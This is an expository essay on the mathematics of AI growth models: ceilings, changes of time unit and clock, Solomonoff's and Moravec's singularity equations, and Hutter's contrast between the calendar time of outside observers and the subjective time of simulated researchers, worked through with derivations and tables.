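### Ceilings and the speed of light

The standard way to include a limit is to subtract a damping term that is tiny at first and grows faster than the rest. For exponential growth, this gives the logistic equation:

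dA/dt = k · A − k · A²/K = k · A · (1 − A/K)

While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The speed peaks at A = K/2, the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, and falls to zero at K. Near K, the gap halves in equal intervals of time, so A approaches K without reaching it. Under the test, this rules out a singularity because f is no longer positive at every level.

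A damping term creates a ceiling only if it eventually catches up with the growth term. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which maintenance costs rise in proportion to population, but output rises faster. The costs slow growth and can make a small city shrink, but in a large city output increasingly exceeds them, so the singularity remains.

It is uncertain where a ceiling for AI would lie. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord lists several limits that may apply much earlier, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or a lack of training data on some subjects. He also considers limits on the speed of progress. If A cannot rise by more than a fixed amount a year, its growth eventually becomes linear. If its relative growth rate has a maximum, perhaps because each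 cycle of improvement takes some minimum time, its growth eventually becomes exponential.

Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that expands for a time t can reach at most a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light. The sphere's volume, 4πc³t³/3, grows as the cube of time. If each region holds a limited amount of matter and energy, the civilisation's total resources can't grow faster than this in the long run, and neither can anything that needs a fixed minimum of resources per unit. Sandberg notes that the case is less clear for knowledge or culture, but the physics of information limits even these to some extent. A one-kilogram sphere with a radius of one metre can store at most about 10^43 bits.

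Expanding in all directions at the speed of light gives cubic growth, a type of polynomial growth whose percentage rate falls over time. After a thousand years, the volume within reach grows by only 0.3% a year. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars. Exponential growth at a continuous rate of 50% a year would multiply resources 200-billion-fold in 52 years, but light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. Exponential growth in resources would therefore have to end long before the galaxy ran out.

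Even if every curve ends at a ceiling, the growth type determines how soon it gets there. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level, growth again starts at 50% a year, and the same damping factor, 1 − A/K, applies to every type. The quadratic takes about 3,500 years to reach half the ceiling, the exponential 27.6 years and the double exponential about 5.4. The hyperbola would have become infinite at year two without the ceiling, and it reaches half the ceiling twelve minutes after that. If the ceiling were a thousand times higher, the exponential would need almost 14 more years to reach half of it, but the hyperbola would still get there at almost exactly year two.

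The growth type matters much less when the ceiling is low. If the ceiling is ten times the starting level, the quadratic curve reaches half of it in 7.0 years, the exponential in 4.4 and the hyperbola in 2.0.

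## Why changing the unit of time leaves the growth type unchanged

Plotting AI progress against months instead of years changes a curve's constants, but not whether it is quadratic, exponential or hyperbolic. For example, a continuous growth rate of 50% a year becomes about 4.2% a month, and the curve is still exponential. The growth type also stays the same if every step of AI research takes a tenth of the time it would have taken. In both cases c · t + d replaces t, where the positive constant c rescales time and d shifts the starting point. The value of c is 1/12 for a change from years to months and 10 for a tenfold speed-up.

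### The proof

Suppose A(t) follows dA/dt = f(A), and let B(t) = A(c · t + d) be the same curve on the new clock. By the chain rule, the slope of B is c times the slope of A at the same level:

dB/dt = c · f(B)

For the power law, this becomes dB/dt = (c · k) · B^r. The constant k becomes c · k, but r stays the same. The shift d drops out because the speed depends only on the level, not on the date.

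Replacing t with c · t + d in the solutions also leaves the growth type unchanged. A polynomial of degree p in t becomes another polynomial of degree p in t. The exponential e^(g·t) becomes e^(g·d) · e^(c·g·t), which is still exponential, with its doubling time divided by c. A hyperbolic curve keeps its exponent, −1/(r−1), but reaches infinity at t = (t\* − d)/c instead of t\*.

The table applies a tenfold speed-up to the three earlier curves that start at level 1 and initially grow at 50% a year.

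| | Quadratic, r = 1/2 | Exponential, r = 1 | Hyperbolic, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | (1 + t/4)² | e^(t/2) | 1/(1 − t/2) |
| Ten times faster | (1 + 5t/2)² | e^(5t) | 1/(1 − 5t) |
| First doubling, original | 1.66 years | 1.39 years | 1 year |
| First doubling, ten times faster | 61 days | 51 days | 37 days |
| Second doubling compared with the first, in both versions | 1.41 times as long | equally long | half as long |
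| Singularity | never | never | year 2, or day 73 |

A uniform speed-up shortens every doubling time by the same factor, so the ratio between successive doubling times, 2^(1−r), stays the same. The exponent r has no units, and only k depends on the unit of time. A forecaster can therefore estimate r from monthly data and use it in a yearly model without converting it.

The result doesn't depend on the power law. For any f, the time needed to reach infinity is the blow-up integral, and on the new clock it is

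∫ dB/(c · f(B)) = (1/c) · ∫ dB/f(B)

Dividing an integral by c does not change whether it is finite, so a uniform speed-up can bring a singularity closer but cannot create one.

A uniform slowdown cannot remove a singularity either. Halving the speed of all research delays the singularity in the hyperbolic example from year two to year four. A slowdown that deepens every year can prevent it, as Ceballos-Lira and colleagues showed, but then c is no longer constant.

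### Why "exponential" has to name a whole family

Running a quadratic ten times faster eventually makes it about a hundred times higher, because (10t)² is 100 · t². After ten years, the original quadratic in the table is at about 12 and the faster one is at 676, and the ratio between them never exceeds 100. The ratio between the two exponentials grows without limit, because e^(5t) divided by e^(t/2) is e^(4.5t). After ten years, the original exponential is at about 148, and the faster one is about 35 quintillion times as high.

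Changing the unit of time leaves the growth type unchanged only if "exponential" covers the whole family A0 · e^(g·t), with any positive growth rate g. Computer scientists usually put two functions in the same class if each stays below some constant multiple of the other. By that rule, e^t and e^(10t) belong to different classes, so the same history of AI could change class when someone relabelled the time axis from years to months.

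Mathematicians met the same problem when they studied groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo. A group's growth function counts the elements one can reach in at most n steps, but the count depends on what counts as one step. On an endless square grid, n steps reach 2n² + 2n + 1 points. If two old steps count as one, the number is 8n² + 4n + 1, which is still quadratic. On an endless road network with four roads meeting at every junction and no loops, n steps reach 2 · 3^n − 1 junctions, or 2 · 9^n − 1 with double steps. The network is the same in both cases, so 3^n and 9^n should count as the same kind of growth.

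*Milnor's Problem on the Growth of Groups and its Consequences* (Grigorchuk, 2011) describes the definition John Milnor adopted, in which two growth functions are equivalent if each stays at or below the other once the other's n is multiplied by some constant. *The Growth of Grigorchuk's Torsion Group* (Bartholdi) calls the resulting classes growth types. All growing exponentials belong to one type, while n and n² belong to different ones. A speed-up therefore preserves a polynomial's degree, so it cannot turn a quadratic into a cubic.

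Milnor also asked whether every group grows either polynomially or exponentially, and Grigorchuk found in 1983 that some groups do neither. Capability curves can also fall between the two types. If f(A) is A/log A, the level eventually grows like e^(√(2t)), which is faster than any polynomial but slower than any exponential. No value of r produces this curve, and running it ten times faster gives e^(√(20t)), which is also between the two types.

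Milnor's rule was enough for groups because they never grow faster than exponentially. Singular curves have no value after t\*, so the rule needs an addition to cover them. For hyperbolic curves, the exponent r identifies the growth type because it stays the same when the unit of time changes.

### Faster researchers and faster tools

Suppose that tomorrow AI researchers and everything they depend on, including experiments, training runs and chip factories, became ten times faster, and then never sped up again. Hutter observes that if an agent and its environment speed up equally, only the speed of their interaction changes. AI would pass through the same levels in the same order, in a tenth of the time. If computing speed would have doubled every two years, it would now double every 73 days. In ten years it would rise by a factor of about a quadrillion instead of 32, but its growth would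 still be exponential.

Some tools would be hard to speed up. If half of each research cycle is thinking and the other half is waiting for experiments and hardware, thinking ten times faster shortens the cycle to 55% of its old length, so research runs about 1.8 times as fast. As long as the split between thinking and waiting stays the same, this speedup is another constant c.

The split may well shift as A rises. The speed-up then varies with A but stays between 1 and 10, so the new curve always lies between A(t) and A(10t). If the original curve never reaches infinity, neither does the new one. An exponential remains exponential under Milnor's rule, though its growth rate may vary between the old rate and ten times that rate. Faster research can create a singularity only if the speed-up keeps growing without limit as A grows.

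### A decade of progress every year

Suppose research by humans alone would have followed A(t), and AI speeds it up to A(10t). Each year then brings as much progress as humans alone would have made in a decade. At the end of his paper, Ord warns that he thinks such a one-off speed-up would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion without changing the shape of the curve.

The danger is that laws, elections and public debate would not speed up with AI. If AI progress ran ten times faster, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace. If these processes also ran ten times faster, people could respond to each new level of AI as well as before. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that the world would have to handle new challenges far faster than its institutions are designed for, with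 little time for deliberation or slow trial and error.

Ord also expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to deliberation inside the companies. This is less certain, since AI could speed up some safety research too. Another of his concerns, which depends less on safety research, is that each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, leaving society little chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. With a release every six months, a tenfold speed-up would put five years of progress at the earlier pace into each release.

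The other is that a small lead could become a large one. If a company three months ahead of its rival gets a tenfold speed-up on reaching a certain level of AI, it makes 30 months' worth of progress before the rival reaches that level. Even if the rival then gets the same speed-up, it remains that far behind. Ord fears that these wider gaps would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

A sped-up exponential can also stay far ahead of a hyperbola until just before the hyperbola's singularity. The earlier hyperbolic curve with r = 1.1, which starts at 50% a year and becomes infinite in year 20, takes about 15 years to reach a million times its starting level. An exponential that starts at the same level but grows ten times as fast gets there in 2.8 years. The hyperbola catches up only eight hours before its singularity, when both curves have grown by a factor of more than 10^43. Any real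 process would hit some limit long before then, and the exponential would reach that limit first despite having no singularity.

### Several speed-ups in a row

One-off speed-ups multiply. A tenfold speed-up followed by a fivefold one makes research fifty times faster than at the start, and the curve then follows dB/dt = 50 · f(B). After any finite number of speed-ups, f is still multiplied by a single constant, so the final growth type matches the original curve's.

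If there is a singularity, its date depends on when the speed-ups happen. A speed-up by a factor c at time s divides only the remaining wait by c, so the singularity moves from t\* to s + (t\* − s)/c. In the hyperbolic example with r = 2, a tenfold speed-up after one year shortens the remaining wait from one year to about 37 days.

Growth can look very different from its final type while speed-ups are still arriving. Suppose that in Solomonoff's argument, where each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, the researchers stop getting faster after ten doublings. Those ten doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, as they would on a hyperbola with a singularity at year four. Every later doubling takes 17 hours. At year four, computing speed is 4,096 times its starting value and growing exponentially. Data from the first ten doublings would fit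 the hyperbola perfectly, with no sign of the later exponential growth.

Even an endless series of speed-ups leaves the type unchanged if their combined effect has a limit. For example, successive gains of 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on never make research more than about 4.8 times as fast. But if the combined effect grows without limit, no constant c can account for it and the type may change. In Solomonoff's original version, as Ord describes it, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

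## How a nonlinear change of clock turns one growth type into another

Suppose one clock shows calendar time t, and a second clock shows s, the amount of research done so far, counted in years of work at today's speed. As long as researchers keep to today's speed, the two clocks agree. If researchers keep getting faster, the second clock runs further and further ahead, and a curve that is exponential on one clock may be hyperbolic on the other. The chain rule connects the two slopes:

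dA/dt = dA/ds · ds/dt

The factor ds/dt is the speed of the second clock, in units of s per calendar year. If it is constant, the change of clock is only a change of unit, and the growth type stays the same. If it varies, some years contain more of s than others, and the type can change. Here are four examples:

| Curve on the second clock | Second clock | Clock speed ds/dt | Curve in calendar time |
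|---|---|---|---|
| e^s, exponential | s = log t | 1/t | t, linear |
| e^s, exponential | s = −log(1 − t) | 1/(1 − t) | 1/(1 − t), hyperbolic |
| 1/(1 − s), hyperbolic | s = 1 − e^(−t) | e^(−t) | e^t, exponential |
| e^s, exponential | s = t² | 2t | e^(t²), super-exponential without a singularity |

Substituting the second column into the first gives the last column. The first example starts at t = 1, where log t is zero, and the others start at t = 0.

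In the first example, e^(log t) equals t. The log t clock keeps slowing down, so its first unit takes 1.7 calendar years, the next 4.7 and the third 12.7. In the second example, s = −log(1 − t), which equals log(1/(1 − t)), so e^s is 1/(1 − t). This clock shows 2.3 at t = 0.9, 4.6 at t = 0.99 and 6.9 at t = 0.999, and it passes every number before t = 1.

The hyperbola in the third example becomes infinite at s = 1. But s = 1 − e^(−t), so the clock approaches 1 without reaching it, and the singularity never happens in calendar time. In the last example, the relative growth rate equals the clock speed, 2t, which rises without limit. The curve e^(t²) therefore eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite at every date because t² is.

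### When a clock creates or removes a singularity

Suppose A grows without bound as time s on the second clock increases, but is finite at every finite s. Then A becomes infinite at a finite calendar date if and only if s also becomes infinite at that date. Hutter describes a simulated society whose computers speed up hyperbolically, so that its subjectively infinite future fits into a finite amount of real time.

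The quantity e^s becomes infinite at a finite time t only if s does, and an infinite clock speed doesn't guarantee that. Suppose s = 0 at t = 0. A clock with speed 1/√(1 − t) becomes infinitely fast at t = 1, but only two units of s have passed by then, so e^s has reached about 7.4. With speed 1/(1 − t), s becomes infinite at t = 1, and so does e^s.

Exponential growth therefore can't reach a singularity if its clock speeds up on a fixed schedule and the speed is finite at every date. In Kurzweil's 2001 double exponential, for example, the clock speed is the level of computing resources, which rises exponentially. Sandberg gives the solution to this model as e^(Ct²), with C a constant, but that is the curve for resources that rise linearly, as in the last example in the table. Both curves are finite at every date, so neither has a singularity.

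If A is singular at some reading s\* on the second clock, the singularity remains if and only if the clock reaches s\* on a finite date. If A has a ceiling, it cannot exceed that ceiling even when s becomes infinite. For example, 2 − e^(−s) approaches 2 without reaching it. On the clock s = −log(1 − t), it becomes 1 + t, a straight line that reaches 2 at t = 1.

### Any curve can become any other

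A suitable clock turns any unbounded, continuously rising curve into any other that starts at the same level. On each calendar date, the second clock reads the value of s at which the original curve reaches the level that the desired curve has on that date. Both curves pass through every level once and in the same order, so the clock always moves forward.

For instance, the clock change s = t/(1 − t) turns the straight line 1 + s into the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), and s = t/(1 + t) turns the hyperbola 1/(1 − s) into the straight line 1 + t.

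So calling AI progress exponential means nothing unless one names the clock. One could even date every event by the number of times A has doubled, which would make progress exponential by definition. A chart that plots capability against the computing power used in training uses that computing power as its clock, and its shape implies nothing about calendar years unless one also knows how computing power grows over time. A claim about growth type is informative only if there is a reason for using its clock other than the shape of the resulting curve.

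### When capability sets the speed of the clock

For AI, the obvious second clock is subjective time, measured by the machines' thinking. A machine running at double speed goes through two subjective years per calendar year. If this speed depends on capability, A, then as A grows in subjective time, it also changes how fast subjective time passes relative to calendar time.

Suppose dA/ds = A^q and the clock runs at speed ds/dt = A^p. The exponent q describes returns per subjective year, and p describes how strongly capability speeds up the clock. Multiplying the two gives

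dA/dt = A^(q+p), so r = q + p

Constants in either equation only change k.

| Growth per subjective year | q | p | r | Growth per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 2 | hyperbolic |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | hyperbolic |
| Quadratic | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | hyperbolic |
| Quadratic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | exponential |
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 1 | exponential |
| Exponential | 1 | −1 | 0 | linear |
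| Hyperbolic | 2 | −1 | 1 | exponential |

If capability grows exponentially per subjective year and speed is proportional to capability, growth is hyperbolic in calendar time. Speed proportional to any positive power of capability also produces a singularity, although a small power puts it a long way off. If speed rises only as 1 + log A, where A is capability, growth is double-exponential and capability never becomes infinite.

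Progress can also slow down in the machines' subjective time while speeding up in calendar time. With q = 1/2 and p = 1, each doubling takes 41% more subjective time than the one before, but 29% less calendar time because the machines are then twice as fast.

In the last two rows, doubling capability halves the speed, as might happen if a system twice as capable needed twice as much computing for each thought. This slowdown is enough to turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth.

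### Two years, one year, six months

The speed-doubling argument from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) also depends on a change of clock. In the version that Hutter quotes, Yudkowsky first says that computing speed doubles every two years, then restates this as every two years of work, and finally as "every two subjective years of work". The three versions fit the past equally well if the researchers were human and always worked at the same speed. They differ once AI systems do the research while running on the computers they are improving.

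From then on, the doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years in total. This sum assumes that the researchers' speed stays fixed during each doubling and then jumps. If speed rises continuously instead, it is 2^(s/2) after s subjective years. A short stretch ds of subjective time then takes 2^(−s/2) · ds of calendar time, and adding up all of these from s = 0 to infinity gives

t\* = 2/log 2 ≈ 2.9 years

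The wait is shorter because the researchers benefit from each improvement immediately, so the first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of two. If they moved to faster chips in two equal steps per doubling, the total wait would be 3.4 years, and with twelve steps it would be just under three. But if every new chip took some minimum calendar time to make, there would be no singularity.

Hutter remarks that Moore's law would in a sense predict its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect. Most of this acceleration doesn't require the trend to last forever. In the continuous version, ten doublings take 20 subjective years, make the researchers 1,024 times as fast, and finish about a day before the singularity. So if the trend held for another 20 subjective years, all but about the last day of the 2.9-year run-up to the singularity would follow.

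The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called Yudkowsky's case the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He quoted its premise that "constant, unenhanced minds" had achieved the past rate of doubling. Damien Sullivan (1998), replying under the same title, disputed this premise because chip designers already used programs to lay out and simulate new chips, so each generation of chips was helping to design the next.

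If Sullivan is right, subjective time had already begun to pass faster than calendar time, and progress per subjective year was slower than it looked. Suppose design speed had been rising as the fourth root of computing speed (p = 1/4). Exponential growth in calendar time (r = 1) then implies q was only 3/4. If AI took over all the research and raised p to 1, r would be 1.75, which still gives a singularity. The objection removes the singularity only if designers had already been speeding up in full proportion to computing speed. In that case q would be zero, and full automation would leave growth exponential.

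*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* includes a related objection. The objection is that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until a century ago, although human brains ran no faster, and that computers then became far faster without a matching rise in the rate of progress. Another contributor answered that there may be a threshold below which computers hardly affect progress. If so, p was close to zero in the past and would jump once machines could do research themselves. This fits the history, but it also means the history provides little evidence about the size of the jump.

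Hutter found this argument the most compelling and quoted Yudkowsky's wording of it. But Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, had already called the passage an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He thought the scenario implausible because nothing justified continuing the doubling time forever, or assuming that AI systems would have exactly the same abilities as people. He also considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed.

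### Moravec's equations

In Moravec's 1999 equations, knowledge W serves as the second clock. Computing power V equals e^W in suitable units, so it grows exponentially on this clock. Who does the research affects how fast W grows over time, but not this exponential relationship.

| Who adds to knowledge | Clock speed dW/dt | Knowledge W | Computing power V |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | t | e^t |
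| Computers | V | log(−1/t) | −1/t |
| Both | 1 + V | log(1/(e^(−t) − 1)) | 1/(e^(−t) − 1) |

In the last two rows, Moravec set t = 0 at the singularity, so earlier dates are negative. The second row is the doubling argument in different units.

Moravec considered the third row the most realistic. In it, people keep working at a steady pace, and growing computing power gradually overtakes them. Long before the singularity, V is tiny and knowledge rises in an almost straight line, as it would with people alone. Close to the singularity, people's contribution hardly matters and V is almost exactly −1/t.

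Computers and people contribute equally when V = 1, which happens at t = −log 2. In these units, log 2 is also the doubling time of Moore's law when people work alone. The singularity therefore comes exactly one such doubling time after computers match people's contribution. If the doubling time is two years, the wait is also two years, compared with 2.9 years in the version where people stop contributing.

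An observer would see little warning of the singularity. With the same two-year doubling time, the singularity is 13.3 years away when computers contribute 1% as much to research as people do, and computing power is doubling every 1.98 years. When they contribute 10% as much, the singularity is 6.9 years away and the doubling time has fallen only to 1.82 years. A forecaster looking only at chip performance could easily mistake such a small change for noise, so the computers' share of the research would be a better indicator.

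Moravec's weaker assumption V = W², combined with dW/dt = 1 + V, gives W = tan t, which starts at zero and first becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. The tangent becomes infinite repeatedly after that, but the model only describes the world up to the first singularity. On the knowledge clock, V grows only quadratically, so q is 1/2. The clock speed is nearly proportional to V once V is large, so p is 1 and V grows with r = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.

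The same reasoning covers the cases between V = W and V = W². If V = W^m, then q is 1 − 1/m and r is 2 − 1/m. So r is above 1 whenever m is above 1, which agrees with Moravec's 2003 equations.

### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff imagined a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training the first one would be expensive, but copying its memory into the next would be cheap, so in his model the main cost of a large workforce of AI researchers would be hardware.

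Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, starting at 1 with people alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Writing a for Solomonoff's constant, the equations are

dc/dt = R · x

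d(log x)/dt = a · c, with a = (log 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

In the second equation, Moore's law follows a clock that measures research work and runs at speed c. When only people do the research, c is 1 and the price of computing halves every four years. Once machines do as much research as the human community, c is 2 and the price halves every two years.

To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = a · c · x and divide it by the first. This gives dx/dc = a · c/R, so x = 1 + a · (c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this into the first equation leaves

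dc/dt = R + a · (c² − 1)/2

For large c, the speed is proportional to c², so c grows hyperbolically. Any positive budget produces a singularity, at

t\* = ∫ dc/(R + a · (c² − 1)/2), taken from 1 to ∞

Solomonoff calculated t\* for three budgets, and Sandberg's survey repeats his figures. Evaluating the integral directly gives slightly earlier dates.

| Budget R | Solomonoff's figure | Direct integration |
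|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The differences are only five to seven weeks and do not affect Solomonoff's argument. He did not explain how he obtained his figures, but a calculation in small time steps would err in this direction if it used the speed at the start of each step, because the speed rises during the step.

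The budget has little effect on when the singularity arrives. Cutting it to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. When the budget is already small, halving it again adds only about four years, the time people alone need to halve the price of computing.

Solomonoff guessed in 1985 that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of halvings would reduce this to about 100 million dollars by 2025, when his model starts. With spending of ten million dollars a year, R is 0.1, which puts the singularity about eleven years later, in 2036. This date also assumes that the software is ready by the time the hardware is affordable. Solomonoff thought that a general theory of problem solving, the main bottleneck in his view, could take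 anywhere from one to fifty years.

With this budget, the machines match the human community after 5.3 years. The whole community reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the singularity.

In the doubling argument, every researcher moves to the latest chips, so research speed is proportional to x. Solomonoff's machines keep the speed they had at purchase, and faster chips only add to the stock. Research speed then rises roughly as the square root of x, so p is 1/2. With q = 1, computing power per dollar grows with r = 1.5 instead of 2, which is still hyperbolic growth.

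In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by n should multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because its parts can share knowledge far better than separate scientists can. If output rises as c^m, then c grows with r = 1 + m. A value of m above 1 strengthens the feedback, but the singularity remains even if much of the extra research duplicates other work and m is well below 1.

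The weakest assumption is that the price keeps falling. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid, and he relied only on growth by a factor of 100, which he considered very likely within the eleven years. Even that growth requires x to rise about 8,700-fold, which means thirteen more halvings of the price after the thousandfold fall he expected by 2025. The two falls together come to almost seven orders of magnitude from 1985. Solomonoff expected that new technologies could provide "several more orders of magnitude", but he admitted that beyond those "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

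## Calendar time and subjective time: who would observe a singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that machines could soon become far faster and far more intelligent than people. In a 2012 paper written partly in response, Hutter asked who would notice this happening. AI researchers who are themselves programs, running on the computers they are improving, would live through more and more years of work per calendar year. Hutter concluded that even if computing power became infinite at a finite date, perhaps nobody would observe an explosion of intelligence.

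### A society that runs faster and faster

Hutter assumes that a computer could simulate everything in nature, including human minds, though he thinks most of his argument would hold under a weaker assumption. A whole society could then run as software. He suggests picturing scanned human brains living in an online virtual world. He calls members of this society insiders and ordinary people outsiders.

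If the computer gets faster and all the extra speed goes into running the whole simulation faster, the insiders' thoughts and clocks speed up by the same factor, so they can't measure any change inside their world. But if they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down. At a thousandfold speed-up, an outsider's one-second nod seems to them to take almost 17 minutes. Hutter adds that outsiders would seem slower but not dumber.

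If the speed-up is hyperbolic, the insiders' endless future can fit into a finite stretch of calendar time, while the outside world appears to them to slow towards a complete halt. This holds only if r, the returns exponent for computing speed, is at most 2. If r is higher, the speed becomes infinite after a finite number of subjective years.

Outsiders can at first record events in the simulation and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. At a thousandfold speed-up, one day's recording takes almost three years to watch. Later even the recording equipment can't keep up, and outsiders can monitor only coarse physical properties such as heat. Any signals they detect may look like noise, because the insiders have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. Insiders could send messages slowly enough for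 a human to follow, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information.

So the insiders notice no acceleration in their own lives, and the outsiders notice acceleration but can't recognise it as intelligence. Hutter compares this to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it.

### One history, two growth types

Suppose the insiders' capability after s subjective years is A = (1 + s/4)², and they run at A times ordinary speed. Each calendar year then contains more subjective years as A rises:

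ds/dt = (1 + s/4)², which gives 1 + s/4 = 1/(1 − t/4)

Squaring the last expression gives A = 1/(1 − t/4)². Capability grows quadratically on the insiders' clock and hyperbolically on the calendar, with a singularity at year four. (In the rule r = q + p, this is q = 1/2 and p = 1.)

| Calendar years | Subjective years | Capability A | Relative growth rate per subjective year | Relative growth rate per calendar year |
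|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 12.5% | 200% |
| 3.9 | 156 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 2,000% |
| 3.99 | 1,596 | 160,000 | 0.125% | 20,000% |

An economist inside the simulation would report that growth had been slowing for as long as anyone could remember. After a thousand subjective years, the calendar outside is still about six days short of year four, and after a million it is eight minutes short. A remains finite at every date in subjective time.

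The two views differ in this way only if the speed-up itself produces the singularity. If capability grew as 1/(1 − s/4) in subjective time s, with speed again equal to A, both groups would observe a singularity, the insiders after four subjective years and the outsiders after two calendar years.

### Is the disagreement about the world?

In the quadratic example, insiders and outsiders agree about every event. Both accept, for example, that capability was 16 when the insiders' clock showed 12 years and the calendar showed three. They differ only in which clock they use for the horizontal axis, so the singularity can seem to be a matter of description.

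Hutter compares this with a black hole, but the observers' experiences are reversed. An astronaut who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, and reaches the singularity at the centre after a finite time by their own watch. A distant observer sees the astronaut slow down and never cross the horizon. In the simulation, the participants experience endless time, while outside observers wait only a finite time.

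Ord recounts that Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had mathematical singularities at both the centre and the horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon was a coordinate singularity, meaning an artefact of the coordinates. The one at the centre is called an essential singularity because no change of coordinates removes it. Ord applies this distinction to measures of capability, but it is also useful for measures of time.

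Switching to the insiders' clock hides the singularity at year four but doesn't remove it. A is finite at every reading of that clock, which makes year four resemble a coordinate singularity. But at a horizon, better coordinates let physicists follow the astronaut through to the other side, while the insiders' clock only assigns larger and larger numbers to times before year four. An outsider's birthday in year five has no date on that clock, so the calendar covers more of what happens.

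Calendar time also matters to outsiders because they live and make decisions in it. Between calendar years 3 and 3.9, the insiders live through 144 years. If outsiders want to inspect the computer, switch it off or bargain with the insiders, they have to do so by a certain calendar date, and learning that progress inside is slowing down gives them no extra time.

The physicist Frank Tipler's cosmology has the same mismatch between clocks, but no outside observers. In *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986), he argues that the universe can process infinitely many bits before its end only if it is closed and ends in a single point, which he calls the Omega Point. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he counts the trips that light makes around the collapsing universe. Infinitely many fit in before the end, so on a clock that ticks once per trip, the end is infinitely far away. He considers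 the number of experiences that living beings have a far more appropriate measure of time near the Omega Point than the time on an ordinary clock.

Sandberg notes that there is no "after" in this theory. Nobody is left to experience ordinary time, so there is little reason to object to Tipler's choice of clock. Hutter's outsiders live on, so the choice of clock matters for them.

The physics behind Tipler's theory is much weaker than the analogy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that the cosmologist George Ellis called Tipler's book a "masterpiece of pseudoscience". It also notes that the theory needs the universe to collapse again, whereas astronomers discovered in 1998 that its expansion is speeding up. Finally, it cites an argument that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations with finite energy, which would also rule out the endless future of Hutter's insiders.

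### What extra speed improves

Tipler thinks only artificial intelligence could steer the collapse in the required way. Chalmers, in a second article called *The Singularity*, objects that Tipler's argument doesn't rule out machines no more intelligent than people doing it. Hutter's cases show why endless computing doesn't imply rising intelligence.

Take an agent that receives one message an hour and spends the hour thinking about it. Extra computing could change this in several ways.

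| Change | Messages per calendar hour | The agent's own time for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 hour |
| Agent and surroundings ten times faster | 10 | 1 hour |
| Only the agent ten times faster | 1 | 10 hours |
| Only the surroundings ten times faster | 10 | 6 minutes |
| Ten agents at the old speed | 1 for each agent | 1 hour |

If an agent and its surroundings both run ten times faster, outsiders get ten times as many decisions per calendar hour, but the decisions are no better. This is Hutter's main argument that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion.

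If only the agent speeds up, it makes better-considered decisions without keeping outsiders waiting any longer. However, it is short of information for the time it experiences, because ten hours now pass on its own clock between messages. Hutter regards reflection as a key part of intelligence, so he expects some real gain, but he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

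Speeding up only an agent's surroundings has the same effect on the agent as slowing the agent down. It can still help, since anyone with slow colleagues would get more done if those colleagues answered faster. The agent's decisions become better informed but less carefully reasoned, and with enough speedup it receives more information than it can process. Hutter points out that the internet already brings people fairly close to instant access to everything.

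Adding agents doesn't change how intelligent each one is. The society makes more inventions per calendar year, and one might see it as more intelligent as a whole, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter doubts that this continues without limit and sees no clear sign that decisions get more intelligent as more people take part. If growth came only from adding machines that ran at ordinary speed, the insiders' subjective time would match calendar time, and they would live to see the singularity date along with everyone else.

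### Would anyone notice?

In reply to Hutter, Chalmers thinks both insiders and outsiders would probably notice something. The speed-up is unlikely to be uniform, so insiders could compare themselves with slower processes. Better algorithms would also change what insiders can do, which would be noticeable even if everything sped up equally. Chalmers agrees that outsiders probably couldn't follow the whole process, but he expects them to see its effects.

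Hutter's account of the hardware supports Chalmers here. Hutter supposes that insiders send out designs, which robots in ordinary factories turn into better computers and better robots. These factories are in the outside world, which seems to slow down from the insiders' point of view. At 1,600 times ordinary speed, insiders wait 400 subjective years for a batch of chips that takes three calendar months. For the speed-up to stay hyperbolic, the factories have to accelerate too, and outsiders would see that. Hutter expects them to witness a massive transformation of matter that they can't understand.

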